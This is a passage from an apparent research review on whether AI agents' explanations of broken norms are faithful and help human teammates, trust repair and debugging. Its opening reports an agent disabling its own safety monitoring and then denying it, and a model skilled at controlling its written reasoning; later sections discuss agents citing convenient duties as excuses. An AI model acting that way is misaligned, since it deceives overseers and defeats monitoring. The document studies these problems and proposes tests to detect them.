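The agents in these experiments had little reason to mislead anyone, unlike an agent that has broken a norm and may face a sanction. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent weakened a safety-monitoring system and then denied it. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of their written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

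The faithfulness of a model's explanations may also depend on how developers train it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites tests of 12 models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training methods than on size. It also cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without making the answers less accurate.

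### What would settle the matter

To find out whether a stated reason is the real one, researchers have to change it and see whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes a version of this test that alters the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds two tests, one of whether the written reasoning contains enough information to produce the answer and one of whether the answer depends on it. Reasoning that passes only the first of these could be a rationalisation of a decision the model reached directly from the question.

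Nobody has yet combined these tests on agents that break norms in the studies described here. Suppose a language-model agent in the office has taken the theory test, skips the meeting for the interview, and explains that its interview duty ranked higher. The real reason might have been that it wanted the certificate. Researchers could rerun the decision with one thing changed:

| Change | If the duty was the reason | If the certificate was the reason |
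|---|---|---|
| Remove the interview duty but keep the certificate | it attends the meeting | it attends the interview |
| Keep the interview duty but make the certificate worthless | it attends the interview | it attends the meeting |

Because a language model's choices vary, they would need to repeat each version perhaps a hundred times. They should also train some agents to have known priorities, as Plunkett and colleagues did, so they could check the explanations directly against those priorities.

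The most revealing step would be to tell half the agents that missing a meeting without a good reason brings a penalty. If those agents cited the interview duty more often than the others, while the reruns showed that the certificate still determined what they did, their explanations would be excuses. If the explanations still matched the reruns even when an honest answer would bring a penalty, across many kinds of norm and over long tasks, developers would have good grounds to rely on such agents' explanations.

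## Whether explanations help human teammates

An explanation can be faithful and still be of no use to a teammate. She may be too busy to read it, or it may tell her something she already knows. Researchers who test explanations on people measure four different outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another:

- **Liking the explanation:** she finds it clear, useful or the right length.
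- **Understanding the agent:** she knows what it is doing and why, and can predict what it will do next.
- **Trusting the agent:** she is willing to rely on it.
- **Performing better:** she and the agent finish their shared task faster or with fewer mistakes.

In the office example, the colleague could like the agent's explanation for missing the meeting and trust the agent more because of it, yet still schedule the next meeting during another interview.

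*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons why explanations should help a team perform better. People who know the agent's plans can fit their own actions around them, and people who understand its reasons will trust it enough to act on what it tells them. Experiments since then give much stronger support to the claim that explanations improve understanding than to the claims that they improve trust and performance.

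### Liking the explanation

Harbers and colleagues tested their idea with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and an agent search a set of rooms and deliver six coloured blocks in a fixed order. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in, so they have to coordinate by message. Sixteen people played twice, each time with a different version of the agent. Both versions announced what they saw and did ("I am going to Room B3"), but only one also stated its goal ("to search for an orange block"). Fifteen of the 16 thought the version with goals gave just enough information, while ten thought the other gave too little.

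More recent work has looked at which information people find useful. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people a questionnaire about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In a typical case, a user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, without the cups. The reason is that the dishwasher is closed and the robot can't open it with its hands full. Participants rated six types of explanation from 1 to 5:

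| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| the circumstances that decided the action | 4.38 |
| those circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| its overall goal | 1.59 |
| a single action | 1.53 |

A goal is worth stating when the listener couldn't have guessed it, so the low rating for goals need not contradict the result from the block game. Someone who has just asked a robot to load the dishwasher already knows its goal. But a player in the block game doesn't know which block the agent is looking for, and the colleague in the office may not know that the agent wants a certificate.

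Winikoff tested whether people prefer the shorter, contrastive answers that his algorithm produces. He collected 161 responses to an online survey and analysed 104 after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered questions about trust inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one contrastive explanations and one no explanations. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for each scenario.

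Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and had no significant preference in the other two. The groups that received explanations also gave them similar ratings for quality and level of detail. People therefore don't always prefer the shorter explanation, which can leave out what the listener wanted to know, as it did in the spatula scenario.

### Understanding the agent

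Players in the block game rated their knowledge of what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7 when it stated its goals and 5.1 when it didn't (*p* = .030). But their ratings for understanding the reasons behind its behaviour barely changed, at 5.9 and 5.7. This is surprising because the agent had added only its reasons. The goals may have mainly helped players keep track of the agent.

People's own ratings of how well they understand an agent are also weaker evidence than their answers to questions about it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues tested understanding directly in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021). They showed 48 people three ten-minute sessions of a person and a robot building a house in Minecraft. Every two minutes they hid the screen and asked what was happening, how the robot made its decisions and what it would do next. Each participant saw one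 session with no explanation, one with a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, and one with a decision tree that showed the robot's rules and highlighted the active branch.

Neither type of explanation helped people follow what was happening, which they could already see. Both helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions (*p* < .05). This makes sense because, unlike an explanation of the current decision, the tree's rules also cover situations that haven't happened yet.

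Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, found a similar benefit among people who worked with agents instead of watching them. They analysed data from 36 people, who each did two simulated tasks, repairing a damaged ship and searching for earthquake victims. In both, the participant had two software teammates with different skills, and any team member could ask another to take over a job. The agents explained their requests and replies in only one of the tasks.

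Participants then predicted when the agents would ask for help and how they would respond to requests. They scored 0.74 out of 1 after working with agents that explained themselves, and 0.59 after working with agents that didn't (*p* = .030). The explanations didn't make them significantly better at choosing the right agent for a job, but with explanations they mentioned workload about twice as often when describing how the team exchanged jobs. Without an explanation, an agent that refuses a job because it is too busy looks the same as one that refuses because it lacks the skill.

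Participants were about equally confident in their predictions with or without explanations. Those who received none therefore did not realize they were missing something, so it would be risky to rely on teammates to notice when they need an explanation.

The later evidence is weaker. Winikoff's participants rated their understanding higher with contrastive than with full explanations in only one of the six scenarios (*p* = .041), which could easily be chance since he tested all six. He didn't ask the group that received no explanations to rate its understanding. The strongest recent support comes from Boggess and colleagues' experiments, in which explanations helped people predict what teams of robots would do. Together, these results are good evidence that an explanation can improve a person's predictions if it gives her information that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal.

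### Trusting the agent

In a second experiment, Paleja and colleagues asked 30 people to build the house themselves while the robot gathered materials and made parts. Each person did this three times, believing they had three different robots, although all three had the same program. Participants rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the robot with no explanation, and felt closer to it. Only the group of 15 that saw a simpler display, without the robot's guesses about what the person was doing, also trusted it more.

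The same year, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, found no effect on trust at all. Their 60 participants each worked with a search-and-rescue robot that found its own way through a partly collapsed building in Minecraft. The participant watched the robot's video feed, marked victims and damage on a map, and exchanged text messages with the robot, which a researcher secretly controlled. Chiou and colleagues compared four policies, with 15 people in each group:

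- **Always explain:** the robot explained every departure from its planned route without waiting for a question.
- **Explain if asked:** the robot explained only when the participant asked.
- **Explain if asked, after practice:** the robot did the same, but participants first had a training session in which they started the conversation.
- **Never explain:** the robot replied to requests for an explanation by saying that it was unable to help.

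Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants could often see for themselves why the robot had changed course, such as when rubble blocked a door, so the explanations may have added little.

Winikoff's survey suggests that the type of explanation matters. He measured trust on a five-point scale after the third scenario for each system, with these median scores:

| | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
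|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

(One passage in his paper swaps the two scores for full explanations, but they are the lowest either way.)

People trusted both systems more with contrastive than with full explanations (*p* = .009 for the robot and .042 for the drone). But neither type differed significantly from giving no explanation, so Winikoff's claim that full explanations reduced trust compared with giving none goes further than his data. In two of the six scenarios, though, people were significantly less confident after a full explanation than after none that the system had done what it should (*p* = .010 and .012).

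Speech may also create expectations that an agent can't meet. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people team up with an agent that had learned to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. At every step, one part of the agent chooses a subtask, such as "place onion in pot", and another part carries it out. The explanations stated only the current subtask. Fourteen people played without explanations, fourteen saw them as text and ten heard them spoken.

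People who heard the agent speak rated their bond with it as a working partner at 3.23 out of 7, much lower than the 4.26 from those who saw text and the 4.65 from those who received no explanations. This difference remained significant after correction for the number of ratings tested. A separate measure of trust showed no difference, but it had only two questions, and people's answers to them weren't very consistent with each other.

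### Whether lower trust is a mistake

Lower trust is a failure if the agent deserved more, but it can also correct excessive trust. Winikoff regards his two systems as trustworthy, which would make the loss of confidence a failure. This seems right for the spatula scenario, one of the two in which confidence fell. Nobody has a good reason to object to flipping a pancake that is ready, so the explanation probably caused the doubt. Winikoff suggests that the explanation was too long or too complex.

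In the other scenario, the drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker but has a low battery, so it flies towards a charging station. The full explanation mentions the battery and the absence of new requests, but not what will happen to the worker. Someone who reads only that the drone went to recharge may assume that it has made arrangements for the worker, while the full explanation makes the omission easier to notice. A participant could then reasonably question the decision, because the drone has put off a commitment.

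Some of the explanations also appear to contain a mistake. In the other two drone scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation gives its task as guiding the rescue worker. The contrastive explanation omits the task. Some of the difference in trust in the drone may therefore be a sensible reaction to an apparent error rather than a general effect of longer explanations.

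The weaker bond in the cooking game looks more like a correction, because the agent chose its subtask again at every step and could announce one thing and then do another. One participant in the text group noticed this and began to watch what the agent did instead of relying on what it said. The silent agent was just as changeable, but it made no announcements to contradict. Fernandes and Sardinha conclude that a speaking agent needs to be able to keep to its plans. They also acknowledge that the quality of the computer-generated voices, which varied between browsers, may have lowered the ratings.

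None of these experiments can answer the question, because none compared an agent that deserved trust with one that didn't. Chiou and colleagues designed their robot to make no mistakes. A good explanation should raise trust in a sound decision and lower it in a faulty one, and an average trust score doesn't show whether it does both. After hearing the agent's explanation, the colleague in the office might reasonably have more trust in its honesty but less in its attendance.

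### Performing better as a team

The early experiments found no general improvement in performance. Teams in the block game took an average of 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without (*p* = .95). In the search-and-rescue experiment, the four groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they marked correctly (*p* = .728), in the accuracy of their maps (*p* = .136) or in workload (*p* = .424).

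Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate number of explanations works best, because a separate analysis found that teams did better when the robot answered a moderate number of "why" questions. But participants decided how many questions to ask, so their performance may have affected how many they asked instead of the reverse. For example, someone who has lost track of the robot may ask "why?" repeatedly. The analysis also didn't count the explanations the robot volunteered. Wang and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that well-timed explanations improve team performance, which is a stronger claim than the comparison between the groups supports.

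In Paleja and colleagues' second experiment, the effect of explanations depended on skill. The researchers divided the 30 participants into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how fast each had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with no explanation, but not with the decision tree. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without, and they were also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about what they were doing. Participants as a whole still rated the robot with the decision tree better, so a designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen a robot that slowed the experts down.

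These results should be treated with some caution because Paleja and colleagues chose the two skill groups after looking at the data, even the "novices" had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and the robot followed rules that the researchers had written by hand.

In Fernandes and Sardinha's more recent experiment, which used a learned agent, explanations again did not improve teams' scores. Teams averaged 125 points without explanations and 114 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = .136). The experiment had too few participants to detect anything but a large effect. Most participants were experienced gamers, so if explanations did hinder them, that would fit the earlier pattern for experts.

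Players who received explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either (*p* = .087). If both groups improved steadily over the four rounds, the players with explanations started about 18 points behind the others and finished about 4 behind. The explanations may have slowed them at first and then helped them learn how the agent behaved. Or the groups may have differed by chance at the start, leaving the weaker players more room to improve. Each round lasted only 80 seconds, so a longer experiment could show whether players with explanations would overtake those without.

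If explanations do slow people down, it isn't clear that added workload is the reason. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant difference in workload between their groups. Schadd and colleagues report mental effort inconsistently. One of their tables lists a significant effect, but in the text they describe only a trend towards less effort with explanations. They also conclude that better understanding didn't improve performance, but the results they report are ratings of how smoothly the team worked, not task scores.

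The results were more likely weak because the teammates didn't need the explanations. Harbers and colleagues suggest that players could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions. Chiou and colleagues add that their robot and its human partner wanted the same things, and that explanations may matter more when goals can conflict. Goals can conflict when an agent is bound by norms. If the agent misses a meeting because of another duty, nobody can tell the reason from its absence, so these experiments probably underestimate the value of an explanation in the office.

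Some evidence also suggests that predictions can help even without reasons. Fernandes and Sardinha describe earlier research in which a separate program predicted an Overcooked-AI agent's next moves and displayed them to its partner, which improved their coordination.

### When an agent should explain itself

An agent that explains everything is distracting. Fernandes and Sardinha first had their agent announce its choices continuously, and the eight students who tried it found this overwhelming. In the final version, the agent spoke at most once every six seconds. It spoke when the player was in its way, its subtask was essential to finishing a soup, it had travelled a certain distance, or it changed subtask.

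Waiting for a question doesn't work well either. When Chiou and colleagues tried the "explain if asked" policy, most people didn't ask the robot for information. The practice session led participants to ask more about the robot's location and progress, but not to ask "why?" more often. An agent therefore needs a way to recognise when an explanation would be welcome.

Surprise is a good predictor of whether someone wants an explanation. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate how surprising each of the robot's actions was on a five-point scale and to say whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the analysis appears to treat them as independent.

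Wang and colleagues turned this finding into a rule for BDI robots:

1. For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set *N*(*a*) of the actions that the user would expect to come next. The designer can fill this set with common pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, or leave it empty.
2. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks whether each action is in the set for the action before it.
3. If it isn't, the robot marks the action as one to explain.
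4. It then adds the action to the set, so that it won't explain the same pair again.

A robot that starts with empty sets therefore explains a lot at first and less as the user gets to know it. It can keep separate sets for each user, because a user who has asked it to clean the kitchen will expect different actions than a user who hasn't.

Just before a marked action, a second procedure determines what the robot will say. It collects the conditions that led to the current plan and finds the next step that will change one of them. In the dishwasher case, the robot could explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going over to open it. Wang and colleagues ran both procedures in a simulation but didn't test them with users.

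The rule is simple enough to add to existing BDI programs, but as published it starts with the second action in a plan, so a designer would also need to compare the first action with whatever the robot did before. The rule also ignores circumstances. Once the robot has explained why it went from the table to the charging station, it won't explain that move again, even if the next time the move leaves a guest waiting for help.

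For an agent under norms, the most serious gap is that the rule can only detect surprising *actions*. If the agent in the office often goes to an interview after a theory test, its colleague will expect this and the rule won't trigger. The rule also can't detect that the agent will miss the meeting, because missing a meeting is not an action. The agent needs a second rule that makes it speak up whenever its plan drops a goal or breaks a norm that somebody else depends on. An agent that decides by argument already has a list of these goals and norms, because the attacks on its plan come from them. It could tell its colleague about the interview as soon as it chose the plan, while she still had time to move the meeting.

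### Testing the four approaches in a team

None of the team experiments described here used explanations from formal arguments. In the closest one, by Schadd and colleagues, agents gave reasons for asking for help or refusing it, but didn't derive them from an argumentation framework. Kasenberg and colleagues tested explanations that compared broken rules, but their participants only read dialogues. Shams and colleagues' proof that their agent always has an answer doesn't show that a busy teammate would benefit from hearing it.

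A fair comparison would need a task in which the agent regularly has to give something up, such as coordinating an earthquake response. Researchers could use a single agent that makes the same decisions for everyone, and assign people at random to one of five groups:

- **Status only:** the agent announces what it will do.
- **Argument:** it also names the goal or norm that defeated the one it gave up.
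- **Beliefs and goals:** it also reports its beliefs, goals and preferences.
- **Plan comparison:** it also shows what would have happened under the plan that the person expected.
- **Written afterwards:** a language model that sees only the agent's actions also writes a reason.

The four types of explanation should be about the same length, since length may account for some of Winikoff's results. In some sessions, the researchers would secretly give the agent a wrong ranking, such as one that puts a minor rule above the hospital. Participants would be able to overrule any decision. This would allow the researchers to measure all four outcomes separately:

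| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Liking | ratings of the explanations |
| Understanding | correct predictions of what the agent will give up in new cases |
| Trust | how often people overrule sound decisions, and how often they overrule faulty ones |
| Performance | survivors helped, and time taken |

The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Fernandes and Sardinha's groups differed by about half a standard deviation. Researchers need about 64 people in each group, or 320 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large between two groups. They should decide in advance how to separate novices from experts, and run enough sessions for people to get used to the agent.

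If the people who received arguments overruled more of the faulty decisions than the other groups did, without overruling more of the sound ones, that would be a strong reason to give teammates arguments. If the status-only group did as well as the rest, the agent could tell teammates only what it is about to do and give its reasons when asked.

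## Whether justifying a broken norm preserves trust

A teammate can understand an agent's decision and still object to it. If a robot takes an odd route, telling her about a blocked corridor usually satisfies her, because she shares the robot's goal. If it breaks a norm, she may know all the facts and still disagree about what mattered most. Suppose the colleague in the office knows that the interview clashed with the meeting, but thinks the agent should have come to the meeting anyway. More details about the timetable won't change her mind. Designers who let agents break norms should expect such disagreements regularly, because every violation sacrifices something that somebody may care about.

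An agent that breaks a norm can still justify its choice by naming the goals, norms or values that the choice upheld. It is less clear that this would help preserve the trust of someone who would have chosen differently.

### Naming the norm that the agent upheld

The best evidence that justifying a broken norm preserves trust comes from *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025). It reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that break one norm to keep another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robots' perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done.

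Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the norm it broke but also credit it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general. This is sensible, because the colleague can hold the missed meeting against the agent and still rely on it to notice and weigh its duties. She couldn't rely on it in that way if it had simply forgotten the meeting.

The same researchers had reported a similar result in 2023, summarised in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025). In dilemmas where both acting and not acting could break a norm, justifications based on moral principles preserved trust and reduced blame, unlike accurate explanations that gave only the cause.

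Other studies have found weaker effects. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021) tested a robot that explained its morally ambiguous behaviour as, for example, good, logical or normal. The type of explanation made no significant difference when people watched the robot on video. People in the room with the robot held it less responsible for one kind of behaviour if it appealed to what was normal, but they didn't trust it more. This may not contradict Phillips and Malle, because a robot that calls its behaviour normal is saying that it is common without saying which value it upheld.

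People also did not trust Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot significantly more when it named the rules at stake, but the study was small enough to have missed a modest effect.

### When the listener pays for the decision

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured trust while people were working with a robot that let them down. Their 38 participants played a computer game in which they searched a burning building and needed a robot's help with some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds because it was helping somebody else to evacuate, which the player couldn't see. It told half the players only "I'm busy." It told the others that it first had to help someone get out of the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10:

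| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It had to help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The agent's reason for refusing did little to soften players' initial reaction, but those who heard it had almost fully regained their trust by the end, when the difference between the groups was significant (*p* = .026). A designer who measured trust only at the moment of refusal would have concluded that the reason made little difference.

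A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that hearing the reason preserved trust. Trust fell by 6.35 points among players who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those who heard the reason. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The study also compared a good reason with almost no reason, so it can't show whether naming a duty works better than naming an ordinary cause, such as a blocked staircase.

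A reason can also make things worse. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, sent 44 students on two virtual military missions each, with a robot or a human partner that could detect explosives and led the way. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. After one mission's explosion, the partner blamed an error: its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Participants rated three aspects of the partner's trustworthiness from 1 to 5:

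| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| **Error:** benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| **Error:** integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **Choice:** benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| **Choice:** integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming an error improved all three ratings. Admitting to a choice improved only the ability rating and further lowered the benevolence rating (*p* = .002), which measures whether the partner had the participant's interests at heart. Robots and humans fared about the same.

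The error explanation may have had an unfair advantage because the partner also admitted that it had failed, which is close to an apology. Every group heard an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one. But neither problem accounts for the fall in benevolence after the partner admitted to a choice.

This result limits what Phillips and Malle's findings can support, because the partner did state the purpose of its choice. The justification most likely failed because saving time is a poor excuse for leading someone towards explosives. The robot's decision in the firefighting game also left the players worse off, but its purpose was to let somebody escape from a fire. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the explosion and changing only the reason, from saving time to helping a wounded soldier.

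If this is right, the office agent probably won't preserve much trust by telling its colleague that it wanted a certificate, because she lost her meeting and the agent gained something for itself.

### Asking first and making amends

An agent can sometimes avoid breaking a norm by asking permission from the person the norm protects. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, gave 20 people puzzles to solve inside a taped "comfort zone" and told them no robot should cross the line. A humanoid robot then had to come closer to scan their work. Each person experienced four versions, in which the robot either asked permission or crossed without asking, and either gave a reason or didn't.

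People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked for permission (*F*(1, 19) = 23.84, *p* < .001). Giving a reason made no significant difference to trust (*p* = .491). Welzel and colleagues describe asking as a lower level of automation, but it also affects whether the robot breaks a norm at all, because a person who agrees lifts the ban.

The experiment is weak evidence against justifications. The robot said only that it needed information for its next task, so it gave its own goal as the reason and cited no norm that would excuse the intrusion. When it crossed without asking, it gave this reason only afterwards. One participant said the reason may have reduced his discomfort, but "still I would not accept it". Another wanted the robot to explain itself before crossing or not at all. With only 20 participants, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

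The office agent could have asked its colleague to move the meeting. If she had agreed, it would have had nothing to justify. But if she had refused and the agent had broken the norm anyway by going to the interview, she might have resented that more than an absence without warning.

After an agent breaks a norm, compensation may restore trust better than an explanation or apology. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after a robot broke people's trust, and found compensation the most effective. The agent could, for example, compensate its colleague by sending her a written account of the funding she had wanted to discuss.

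### Giving reasons for refusing a command

An agent may also have to disobey a person in order to keep a norm, and it may have more than one reason to do so. Hanson and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which somebody tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot would struggle to push the cup and would almost certainly fail to throw it, so it could refuse because the act is wrong or because it is likely to fail. Each participant watched three of the nine combinations and chose the best refusal for each:

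| Reason given for refusing | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| The robot might fail | 13 |

People wanted the robot to mention the norm in 89% of cases, and neither the harm nor the difficulty made much difference. They were almost evenly split on whether it should also mention its limited ability. Those who wanted both reasons often thought this would give people a better idea of what the robot could do, while some of the others felt its throwing skills should have nothing to do with the decision. Participants already knew about the robot's limits, which may have made the second reason seem less useful. The study measured which answer people preferred, not how much they trusted the robot.

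Always citing moral grounds for a robot's refusals could be dangerous. If the robot refused only because it couldn't lift the cup, a moral explanation would misstate its reason, and its owner would wrongly believe that it would refuse to do harm even when it was strong enough to.

### Trust that the agent has not earned

An untrustworthy agent can give the same justification as a trustworthy one. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that if a robot is good at repairing trust but can't do a task any better, people are likely to trust it when they shouldn't. In the firefighting game, a robot that had been standing idle could have claimed it was evacuating someone, and the players couldn't have checked.

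Some of the most effective answers are ones a dishonest agent would want to give. Kox and colleagues' partner seemed more benevolent when it blamed its sensor than when it admitted to a choice, so an agent that optimised only for its ratings would call every choice an error. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that departed from a person's directions repaired trust best by blaming outside circumstances. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) describes a study in which a tax accountant was accused of deliberately filing taxes improperly. People trusted an accountant who denied responsibility more than one who apologised. Training an agent to maximise people's trust could easily produce one that makes excuses.

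People don't accept every justification for a broken norm. Vonasch and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that offered people a cookie and two dollars, explaining that it had eaten cookies with friends. People found the explanation implausible and trusted the robot less. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military ethics, participants often doubted a robot's moral authority even when they agreed with its advice. Some violations may also be very hard to excuse. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), which asked people about robots that deceive, participants offered the fewest justifications for a robot that concealed something about itself.

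These reactions protect people from strange excuses and some serious violations, but not from a plausible lie, because an excuse such as "I was helping someone to evacuate" sounds equally good whether or not it is true.

Researchers could distinguish earned from unearned trust by using two agents that behave identically at first. Both miss a meeting to attend an interview. The honest agent does so because the interview is the more important duty. The other agent does whatever benefits it most and then cites any duty that fits. Half the people working with each agent would hear it say that the interview was the more important duty, and the other half would hear only that the interview was at the same time as the meeting. Everyone would then watch the agent handle further conflicts, including some in which the more important duty brings it no benefit, and decide each time whether to overrule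 it.

Suppose that people who hear only the explanation accept 60% of each agent's later decisions. If adding the justification raised this to 75% for both agents, it would be persuasive but uninformative. If it raised acceptance to 75% for the honest agent and lowered it to 45% for the other, it would have helped people judge the agents, because they could check each agent's later conduct against the ranking it had stated. Trust ratings taken just after the first missed meeting couldn't reveal this difference, because the two agents would have said and done the same things up to that point.

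### Which methods can name the competing norm

The experiments support answers that name a competing norm. An agent that decides by argument can readily give such answers, because it has a goal or another norm to cite for every norm that a justified plan breaks. In the office example, it could cite the strike instead of the interview duty, but Phillips and Malle's results suggest that it should cite the duty.

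Even this answer makes the agent look better than it should, because a colleague who hears only about two conflicting duties may think the agent had no choice. Plan 1 would have broken no norm, but the agent rejected that plan because it left out the certificate. The agent took the theory test to earn the certificate, and the interview duty applied only because it took the test. The explanation "I took the test to earn a certificate, and then I couldn't keep both duties" is less flattering, but it gives the colleague a better idea of what the agent will do next time.

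Other methods can also identify the competing norm if the designer has represented it, whether as a ranked rule, a branch of a goal-plan tree or a labelled penalty.

A language model can name a competing norm without any of this preparation, and listeners may respond just as well even if that norm did not influence its decision.

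## Whether explanations help developers find faults

A developer can check an explanation by changing the supposed cause in the program and running it again. If the explanation is correct, the behaviour should change. Researchers can therefore judge explanations by how many faults developers find with them and how quickly. By this measure, experiments on ordinary software strongly support tools that answer "why" questions. Several researchers have built similar tools for agents, but most of their tests show that the tools work without showing that they help developers find faults faster.

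### Why agent programs are hard to debug

The usual way to find a fault is to run the program again and watch it go wrong. This works badly when several agents act at once in a changing environment, because the same program can behave differently each time. Koeman (2019), in *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents*, measured this using programs that students had written to make robots deliver coloured blocks. With one agent, every known failure recurred on every run, but with three agents, reproducing them all took an average of 11 runs, and in a few cases as many as 300.

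Even when a failure recurs, its cause may be hard to find. Agent programs most often fail by not choosing the right action, and Koeman found that the fault behind this failure usually occurred much earlier in the run.

An agent's ability to recover from an error can also hide that error. Winikoff gives an example from a single-robot version of the block game that Harbers and colleagues used to study teams. The robot has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. It delivers the first two and picks up a blue one. It then goes to a second blue block and tries to pick that up too, which fails because it can hold only one. After the failure, the program tries its next plan, which is to deliver the block the robot is already holding. Someone who checked only the deliveries would see three correct blocks and no sign of a fault.

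Ahlbrecht reports in *An algorithmic debugging approach for BDI agents* that entrants in an annual contest for agent programmers regularly name debugging as one of their most time-consuming tasks. Many rely on simple logging statements to work out what their agents are doing.

### The Whyline

Debuggers that answer "why?" questions originated in ordinary programming. Developers usually begin by guessing which code caused a fault, and the guess is often wrong. Ko and Myers built a tool called the Whyline that lets developers start from the program's output instead. The developer picks a question about the output from a menu, and the tool works back through a recording of the program's run to find the events that caused the output or prevented it.

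In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers tested the first version of the Whyline in 2004 with Alice, a simple language for creating animated 3D worlds. Participants had 90 minutes to program a Pac-Man game with six features. One of them expected Pac-Man to shrink when a ghost touched him, and asked the Whyline why he hadn't. The answer showed that he had already eaten the big dot, which stops the ghost from chasing him. The program was working correctly, and asking the question saved her from looking for a fault that didn't exist.

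The five people with the Whyline completed an average of 3.2 features, compared with 2.25 for four people in an earlier study without it. Six problems came up in both studies, and people with the Whyline diagnosed them 7.8 times as fast on average. For example, one programmer without it took 182 seconds to find out why Pac-Man moved down instead of right, while one with it took 28 seconds. The real benefit may be smaller, because the groups were small, Ko and Myers did not assign people to them at random, and they could compare times only for problems that occurred in both studies.

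A later experiment is more convincing. In 2009, Ko and Myers, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, gave 20 software engineering students two real faults from a 150,000-line program and half an hour for each. Ten students had the Whyline. The other ten had the same interface with a conventional debugger, which pauses the program at chosen lines. The results were as follows:

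| Task | Solved with the Whyline | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Find why a list omits classes that share a name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the first task, the students with the Whyline were also about twice as fast. Those without it mostly searched the code for likely words. None of the students knew the program beforehand or could edit it, so the benefit may be smaller for developers working on their own code.

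In the second task, students took a long time to understand what was wrong with the faulty code even after they had found it. Ko and Myers explain that the Whyline shows the causes of a program's output but has no information about what the program is supposed to do. This limit matters even more for an agent bound by norms, because the fault may be in a rule that the program follows perfectly.

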